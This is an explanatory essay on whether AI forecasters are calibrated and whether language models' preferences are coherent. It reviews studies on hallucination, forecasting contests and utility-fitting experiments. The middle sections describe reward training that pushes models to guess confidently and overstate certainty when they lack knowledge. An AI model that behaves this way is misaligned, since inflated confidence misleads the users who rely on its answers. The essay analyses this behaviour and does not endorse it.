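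If there were a wedding on each of the ten days, couples who followed A would always choose the garden and average 70. Couples who followed B would move to the hall only on the three wet days and average 88, the highest possible score. B's errors don't lower the couples' scores, because 80% is above the 40% threshold and 10% is below it.

Miscalibration is also easier to fix than a lack of information. Anyone who has studied B's record can read its 80% as something closer to 100%, and C's forecasts become excellent once the reader swaps them, but relabelling A's forecasts can't make them informative.

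Calibration alone is a weak standard. A forecaster can meet it by predicting rain with its long-run frequency every day, and doesn't even need to know that frequency. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather, by using only the record of past forecasts and outcomes and choosing forecasts partly at random.

### What a coherent forecaster must expect

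In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian must expect to be calibrated. Suppose the wedding adviser forecasts rain every day, learns each evening whether it rained, and updates by Bayes' rule. When its credence in rain is 0.3, it expects an average error (outcome minus forecast) of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × (−0.3) = 0. By its own credences, each forecast is like a fair bet, and the average gain from fair bets tends to zero over a long run. So if the adviser gives a 30% chance of rain on infinitely many days, it must be certain that the long-run share of those days with rain will be 30%. The same is true if we count only Mondays, or only days that follow a wet day, as long as each day is chosen before its outcome is known.

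A forecaster can be certain that it will be well calibrated and still be wrong. For example, a forecaster that treats every question as the toss of a fair coin is certain that half of all days will be wet. If only 30% are, it will always be miscalibrated. Dawid thought that the theorem counted against coherence as a standard. A sensible forecaster with a bad record would suspect its assumptions, but this one gave a bad record zero probability from the start. A forecaster that started by giving some probability to every possible frequency of rain would learn from the same record.

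Dawid's theorem also depends on the daily feedback. Suppose an adviser gives 50% to each of a hundred events that all depend on one election. Either all of them will happen or none will, so the adviser knows in advance that it will look badly miscalibrated, even though it is coherent. Language models usually forecast without learning the outcomes of their earlier forecasts, so the theorem is even less reassuring about them.

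Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of twenty days, and it rains on six of them. Asked separately for the chance of a dry day, the forecaster gives 90% on ten of the days, nine of which are dry, and 50% on the other ten, five of which are dry. All of these probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the two given for each day add up to either 120% or 80% instead of 100%.

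### Where a language model's calibration comes from

Pretraining rewards calibrated predictions of text. For each token in the training text, the network's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. This is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. If "rain" follows a passage 30% of the time and "sun" 70%, the network gets the lowest average penalty by predicting those same probabilities.

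Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why training should produce such figures. Suppose the statements that a model rates above some probability threshold receive 60% of its total probability but make up only 50% of the training text. Scaling their probabilities down would lower the training penalty, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Any network flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with only a small gap between the two percentages. Because the argument covers a single threshold, it supports only a weak form of calibration, which a model that spread its probability evenly over all plausible statements would also satisfy.

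Where writers repeat a myth more often than they correct it, a model calibrated to their text gives the myth a high probability.

A calibrated model would produce some errors even if its training text contained none. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the example of an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays stated in the training text appear there exactly once. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthdays drawn from the same source would then be new to the model. The model has learnt that such sentences contain a date, but not which date, so it spreads its probability over the calendar. Sampling then produces one of 365 dates, stated as if it were known. The model should therefore hallucinate, that is, state a plausible falsehood, on at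 least about 20% of birthdays.

Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing writing with judging. They use the language model to classify statements as valid or not, in an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and prove roughly that:

share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misclassifies

If a birthday does not appear in the training text, the classifier can only guess and is wrong half the time, so nearly every such birthday the model writes will be wrong. The full inequality also subtracts the calibration gap, so a model can avoid these errors by being badly calibrated as a predictor of text, for example by always answering "I don't know".

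A model that gives each date a probability of 1 in 365 accurately represents its own ignorance. Falsehoods come from the software turning those probabilities into one definite statement, not from the probabilities themselves. If the model instead wrote "I don't know, so any one date has a chance of about 0.3%", its stated confidence would be calibrated and it would not hallucinate.

Early tests found good calibration in large models. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models are generally calibrated about which questions they can answer, according to a summary in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that adjusts a network towards outputs that earn a reward. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities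 that the pretrained model gave to the letters A to D matched how often each was right, but they matched much less well after reinforcement learning.

### How rewards for right answers damage calibration

Reinforcement learning can make a model poorly calibrated without removing any of its knowledge. Suppose that on questions of a certain type, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A calibrated model that samples A 60% of the time and B 40% is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while a model that always answers A is right 60% of the time. If each right answer earns one point of reward, training pushes the model's probability for A towards 100% because always answering A earns the most reward, even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

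The same reward discourages a model from admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on them, gets about 10 right and scores about 70, but also gives about 30 false answers.

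Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations survive post-training: developers compete on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

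p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). Answering with 60% confidence is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. With 80% confidence it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, and the model that guessed on 40 questions would fall from 70 points to 40, behind the model that abstained.

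The arithmetic is correct, but the causal claim is less certain because Kalai and colleagues did not test whether models hallucinate less when benchmarks change their scoring. Developers could also train models for honesty regardless of what leaderboards reward. A test with one threshold only checks whether a model's confidence is above or below it, so at a threshold of 75%, a model that was 76% sure would behave the same as one that was 99% sure.

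### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a different reward. Their model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point if the answer is right, minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating certainty gives an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while stating 0.6 gives 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. In general, the best probability q to state is the true probability p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

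Not every proper scoring rule has this effect. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could score 0 instead by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other question sets. In the table, discrimination is the chance that the model gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.50 is no better than a coin toss.

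| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | Discrimination | Brier score | ECE | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

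The model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for right answers was wrong on 37% of questions. Its Brier score and ECE were both 0.37, the same as if it had given 100% confidence every time. Rewarding confidence that matched accuracy nearly eliminated the miscalibration, with almost no loss of accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

Murphy's decomposition shows that most of the improvement came from the model learning how often it is right overall, and a smaller part from learning which of its answers are more likely to be wrong. A model that was right on 62.1% of questions and always stated 62.1% confidence would have no miscalibration and a Brier score of 0.235, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21. On unfamiliar tasks, the trained model's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average, though ordinary training made calibration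 on those tasks worse than it was before training.

The pretrained model's poor result is consistent with the GPT-4 finding because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI measured the probabilities that the network gave to the answer letters, while Damani and colleagues asked the model to write down a number. A network can have well-calibrated token probabilities and still be bad at stating its confidence. For the model trained on right answers, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other measure in the table. But they were far too high, because the model had usually settled on an answer in its reasoning text before it reached the final line. Relabelling could correct much of this overconfidence, as with forecaster B.

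### AI forecasters against people

Developers' figures on hallucination measure something narrower than calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports hallucination performance on cases that users had flagged. These cases can show whether a new model repeats mistakes that people noticed, but not how often it errs in ordinary use, and they leave out falsehoods that nobody recognised. Even a reliable error rate would not show whether a model is calibrated, because that also depends on how confident the model says it is. A model that is wrong in 10% of its answers is calibrated if it states 90% confidence each time, and overconfident if it states 99%.

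Forecasting contests are a harder test of stated probabilities because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. Their scores combine calibration with resolution, so they measure overall accuracy. AI systems' scores improved a great deal between 2025 and late 2026, and the best systems now score about as well as expert human forecasters on short-term questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and half from "market" questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, describes a scale from 0 to 100%, where 50% corresponds to an uninformed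 guess. The scores are Brier scores, which need adjusting because the uncertainty term differs between sets of questions. In a desert where it rains on 3% of days, for example, a forecaster who always gives 3% scores 0.029 without any skill.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, uses several language models and a search process that gathers recent news. Comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results fail to show a difference in accuracy,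 which is weaker than showing equality. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024, and it acknowledges that its statistical method for linking them to the current questions grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also argues that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss and revise them in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, but the institute's own caveats support part of its complaint.

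Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. An earlier analysis by the institute found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices in its prompt. A copied price may be well calibrated and useful to the person who asked, but the traders deserve the credit. However, the analysis covered an older model and doesn't show how much Cassi's system relies on prices.

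As a counterexample, Good Judgment cites the American interest rate cut of September 2025, which superforecasters gave a 100% chance while the market stayed in the low 90s. This is weak evidence, because a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.006 on the Brier score when the event happens, and a forecaster who habitually rounds 92% up to 100% will score much worse when it doesn't.

Another objection, raised by one respondent in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is that with enough AI entries, one will pass the human mark by chance. If twenty weaker systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, at least one would succeed 64% of the time. This is a good reason to distrust a single winner, but it is less convincing against the 17 submissions that ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions in the institute's preliminary results.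 Still, systems that answer the same questions can get lucky together.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of the old human baseline by recruiting a team of professional forecasters for each tournament in its FutureEval series. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 tournament, in which the ten professionals could discuss the questions and see one another's forecasts, but the bots could not. Metaculus compares the professionals with a team of the ten best bots. To score the bot team on a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. The bots score about −20 if they gave the outcome 41% and the professionals gave it 50%.

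The bot team scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, then −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in the next three comparisons. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the team reached −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. Adding more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

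On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Questions included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and the most points went to entrants whose forecasts stayed closest to the truth for longest. One developer in Texas built the winning bot, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. The Cup measures accuracy over about four months against whoever enters, and the entrants may not be the world's best forecasters.

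None of these contests covers forecasts over many years, and a good overall score can hide weaknesses. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) says that AI agents sometimes misapply probability and put too much confidence in their reasoning, as people do. Its author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen.

AI systems seem to have particular trouble with conditional forecasts, such as how likely a recession is if the government raises taxes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasts, but they had no current measurement. Anyone who uses forecasts to choose between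 actions needs conditional probabilities, so a high rank on ordinary questions may overstate how useful an AI forecaster is for making decisions.

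## Preferences that fit together

Even with an accurate forecast, the adviser needs to know the couple's preferences to decide where to hold the wedding. At a 30% chance of rain, the adviser should keep the party in the garden if the couple's preferences give the hall a score of 60, but move it indoors if they give the hall 80. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out an exact standard for whether preferences fit together.

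### The axioms of expected utility

The standard covers choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. A garden wedding with a 30% chance of rain is a lottery. The hall counts as one too, with a single certain outcome. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
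- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A couple who rank a dry garden above the hall and the hall above a wet garden must be indifferent between garden and hall at some chance of rain.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that includes A to the same gamble with B in A's place. Suppose the couple prefer the garden to the hall, and there is a 50% chance that they will have to postpone the wedding. They should still prefer to book the garden, because the postponement would affect both bookings equally.

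Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if one can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

We can find the numbers by giving the dry garden a utility of 100 and the wet garden 0, then finding the chance of dry weather at which the couple are indifferent between the garden and the hall. If that chance is 60%, the hall's utility must be 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. The end points are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. If we used 1 and 0 instead, the hall's utility would be 0.6 and the couple would make the same choices.

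The axioms, like the textbook definition of a rational agent, don't restrict how the agent chooses or what it may want. A couple who prefer a wet wedding to a dry one don't break any of the axioms, and neither do a couple who dread rain so much that they score the hall at 90.

People often break independence. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that most of their subjects preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 3,000 has more than 0.8 times the utility of 4,000, and the second implies that it has less.

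### Losing money to a cycle

An agent that breaks transitivity can lose money through a series of trades, each of which it wants to make. Take the adviser that ranks the garden above the marquee, the marquee above the hall and the hall above the garden. It has a booking for the hall, and a trader charges a fee of 10 per swap:

1. The adviser pays 10 to swap the hall for the marquee, which it prefers.
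2. It pays 10 to swap the marquee for the garden, which it prefers.
3. It pays 10 to swap the garden for the hall, which it prefers.

It now has the hall again and is 30 poorer. After ten rounds it would be 300 poorer. This is a money pump, and it works if the fee is small enough that each swap still seems worth making and the agent judges each offer separately. An adviser that foresaw all three swaps could refuse the first. People disagree about whether the risk of such losses would push advanced AI towards the axioms, and about whether a rational agent must satisfy completeness.

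### Turning a model's choices into utilities

Researchers usually test a language model's preferences by asking it to choose between descriptions of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". Because sampled answers vary, they generally asked each question ten times. They swapped the two options to cancel out any habit of favouring one letter. This gives a percentage for each pair, such as the model choosing the kayak 5% of the time.

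A model that sometimes picks the worse option can still have coherent preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies this to investments. A model may occasionally choose a portfolio with a lower expected return and higher risk without violating the relevant axiom, because the axiom concerns only which portfolio the model is more likely to choose.

To turn percentages into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μx and variance σx². The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw, so

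P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the fraction is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and the model should choose x about 76% of the time. That rises to about 92% if the means differ by 2 and falls to 50% if they are equal.

Researchers find the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices, then check the fit on choices they held back. The means rank all the outcomes in a single order, so the formula can't reproduce a cycle. If a language model usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the formula must get at least one of those pairs wrong. Its predictive accuracy therefore measures how coherent the preferences are.

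### Coherence across 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 500 outcomes and 23 models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Coin tosses would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general exam for language models, produced fewer cycles, and their fitted utilities predicted more of the held-back choices.

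Utilities also fit the choices of newer models well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, on four kinds of outcome: government policies, and saving lives that differed by religion, by nationality or by animal species. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and never less than 88.9%.

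To test whether models' preferences follow expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, as if it were an ordinary outcome, and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's prizes. The gap shrank as models became more capable, including for events whose probabilities the model had to estimate itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 roughly matched the average over the possible candidates.

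The fitting method doesn't guarantee this result, which makes it more impressive than it may look. The method sets the distance between two outcomes by how often the model prefers one to the other, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities depend on which gambles the agent accepts. A model could rank every outcome consistently and still fail the lottery test. However, the average gap has not shrunk to zero, and the test doesn't check continuity and independence separately.

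Preferences can be coherent and still objectionable. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. I treat this ratio with caution because they calculated it by assuming that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so that each doubling adds the same amount of utility. On such a curve, a small difference in utility can correspond to a large ratio of lives.

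### Making one option better

Suppose a model prefers an excellent electricity generator to a decent one, and a decent one to a kayak. It should then also prefer the excellent generator to the kayak. If it prefers the kayak to the excellent generator, its preferences form a cycle, and a trader could keep taking its money by charging it for each swap to an item it prefers.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built a test on this idea in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-step ladders. They checked the ladders with another model, GPT-5.5, and kept 100 of the 146. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, asking each question ten times in each order.

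For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates. A curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls along the ladder. For example, a curve of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 48%. Each model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that pass. A curve has a clear trend if a statistical test shows that the win rate tends to rise along the ladder. The table covers the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning text.

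| Model | Curves that never fall: no reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a clear trend: no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
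| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity by 17 to 33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 family, made little difference for Opus and Nemotron, and lowered it for GLM-4.5. Larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini beat standard GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0%, slightly above standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

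The models understood the ladders. When Ajayi and colleagues asked them to choose directly between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time on average. Standard GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0% of the time, but only 41.3% of its curves rose or stayed level throughout. Framing effects in people follow a similar pattern.

### How strict the ladder test is

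A curve has six steps up and fails if it dips at any of them. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a dip, only 0.95⁶ = 74% of curves would pass. By the same arithmetic, standard GPT-5.4's 41.3% pass rate corresponds to a dip at about 14% of steps, and Opus 4.6's 80.1% to a dip at about 4%. A dip also doesn't always mean that the preferences form a cycle. If the win rate falls from 90% to 80%, the model still usually prefers the ladder statement at both steps.

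It is hard to tell how much of this is noise. Ajayi and colleagues had the models always give their most likely answer, so asking the same question ten times provides little more information than asking it once. When a model has almost no preference, a trivial difference in wording can flip all ten answers. They describe two calculations that would help separate chance dips from real reversals, but report no results for either. They also acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for a model to tell apart.

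I think a bigger problem is that a flat curve passes. A model that always chose the kayak, however good the generator, would have seven win rates of 0% and a perfect score. This is coherent, because even the best generator may be worth less than a cure for cancer. But a model can therefore score well by being insensitive to the differences between steps, much as a forecaster can pass some consistency checks by always answering 50%. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curve was notably flat. In all six models in the table, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a clear trend, so some of the improvement from reasoning may come from flatter curves.

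Some of the detailed findings are based on very little data. Ajayi and colleagues report that models are least coherent about religion and personal freedom, and suggest that the training text is contradictory on these subjects. But they used only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom.

### Why the two studies disagree

Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in very few triples, while Ajayi and colleagues found that about 40% of whole curves failed on average. These rates are measured on different units, so a low error rate on single comparisons can produce a high failure rate on curves.

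The comparisons also differ in difficulty. The 500 outcomes range from receiving $10 to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, so a model that ranks outcomes only roughly can still get many of the choices right. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are harder to rank because they are close together by design. Ajayi and colleagues also removed outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as sums of money, which models would probably have ranked well.

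Most importantly, it is easier to fit a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes than to predict choices about new ones. Some set of numbers will fit any complete and transitive preferences over a finite list. Mazeika and colleagues tested their utilities on held-back pairs, which guards against a fit that merely memorises the answers. But the outcomes in those pairs had already appeared in other pairs, so the software had a rough estimate of how much the model valued each one. A ladder changes the outcome itself. If the model valued generators for what they can do, its choices should change in a regular way as the generators improve.

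I think both findings are right about the models they cover. Language models have a fairly stable rough ranking of outcomes that differ a lot, but their rankings of similar outcomes are unreliable. For an adviser that has to choose between two similar halls, the unreliability matters more.

### Order and wording

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions inside long programming tasks. But the order of the options still affected some answers. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose "A" whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. They note that GPT-4o always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and always chose the car when it was $1,000. Counting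 such order-dependent pairs as 50–50 also made the fitted utilities more accurate.

But averaging over orders can create a ranking that the model never shows in any one set of answers. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, all without reasoning, which of two acts was morally worse. The acts broke seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, covering six levels of severity in two orders.

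In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking of seven items only about 0.24% of the time. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, it moved physical harm from the worst kind of act in Grok's ranking to the second least bad.

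When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a neat ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual rankings.

Indifference could explain some of this. Two acts of equal severity may be about equally wrong, in which case the order they are presented in would decide the answer. The model's preferences would then be less defective than they look, but that doesn't help the user, who normally asks once and in one order.

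### One ranking or several

A cycle can also come from a mixture of perfectly consistent rankings. Suppose the wedding adviser contains three points of view, and one of them, picked at random, determines each answer:

- garden above marquee above hall
- marquee above hall above garden
- hall above garden above marquee

Two of the three points of view rank the garden above the marquee, two rank the marquee above the hall, and two rank the hall above the garden. Over many questions, the adviser's usual answers therefore form a cycle, even though each point of view is transitive on its own. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in elections in the eighteenth century.

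*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models for this pattern. The models were asked which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

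Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single ranking with random noise could produce such answers. Under simple noise models, if x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x should beat z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. In nearly every combination of AI model and task, the answers broke this rule too often to fit such a ranking, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

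This rules out less than it seems to, because the rule assumes equal noise for every item, and Mazeika and colleagues' formula does not. For example, if x, y and z have means of 3, 2 and 0 and variances of 24, 1 and 1, then x beats y 58% of the time, y beats z 92% of the time, and x beats z only 73% of the time. These probabilities break the rule even though they come from a single ranking. But no choice of variances can produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete.

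A mixture of up to five rankings generally predicted held-out answers as well as or better than a single ranking, and it helped most on the questions about the runaway car and the half-lives. On the car question, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers, which mostly protected children and pregnant women. Describing the answers of Gemma 3 12B, an earlier and smaller model, took about two.

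A model that ranks the same options in several different ways does not necessarily have several sets of values. When ranking 50 cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in some rankings and 41st in its most common one. City populations have a correct order, so the inconsistency can only come from confusion about the facts. Similarly, a model with incoherent preferences about policies may simply have inconsistent beliefs about what those policies would do.

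### Choices under a budget

Economists often test people's preferences by giving them a series of budgets to spend. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical version. Over 25 rounds, the agent divides 100 points between two accounts whose exchange rates change each time, and then receives the money in one of them, picked at random.

Suppose that in the first round a point buys $2 in the red account or $1 in the blue one, and the agent puts all 100 of its points in blue. It gets $100, but it could have had $100 in red for only 50 points. In the next round the rates are reversed, and the agent puts everything in red, although it could have had $100 in blue for only 50 points. The first choice implies that the agent prefers $100 in blue to $100 in red, and the second implies the opposite. Economists call the rule against such contradictions the generalised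 axiom of revealed preference. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices fits some utility function if and only if it obeys this rule.

The usual score is 1 if there are no contradictions. Otherwise, it is the fraction of the budgets left after shrinking them just enough to remove the contradictions. In the example, the budgets would have to shrink by half, so the score is 0.5.

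In an early test, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT budgets for decisions about risk, time, food and sharing money with others. GPT was more consistent than human subjects. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that GPT's average consistency scores were above 0.997 in all four areas. The scores changed little when the sampling was more or less random, or when GPT was told to answer as someone of a particular age or gender, but they did change when the prompt described the choice differently.

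With only two goods, though, an agent can score highly by following a fixed rule. A program that put 50 points in each account every time would score a perfect 1, because those choices maximise the product of the two amounts. So the test can't distinguish such a program from an agent that weighs its options.

Later results are more mixed. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 study by Wen in which models obeyed the axiom much less often after being told to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert. The survey of reinforcement learning concludes that results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the type of decision.

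### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

A utility function fitted to a model's choices between "A" and "B" may not predict its answers to open questions. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with questions such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility a little over 60% of the time. This is well above chance when there are many options, but the utility function still failed to predict more than a third of the answers.

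Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the preferences work as incentives. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, as entries in a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other models then judged pairs of entries without seeing which outcome was at stake.

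Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so any effect must be small. The models were capable of better work, since entries won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to work hard.

Some outcomes did affect the work. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no outcome attached, probably because training had taught the models to avoid such causes. Most of the outcomes in the main test were lives saved, which are good even when ranked low. The experiment therefore shows that a model's ranking of nationalities or animal species doesn't noticeably change how well it writes, but it doesn't show that a model's preferences never affect what it does.

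## Achieving goals and the subgoals on the way

An adviser with coherent preferences may still be bad at getting what it prefers. An effective agent chooses the action with the best expected result for its goal, given what it knows and what it can do. Results alone don't measure effectiveness, because they also depend on luck and ability.

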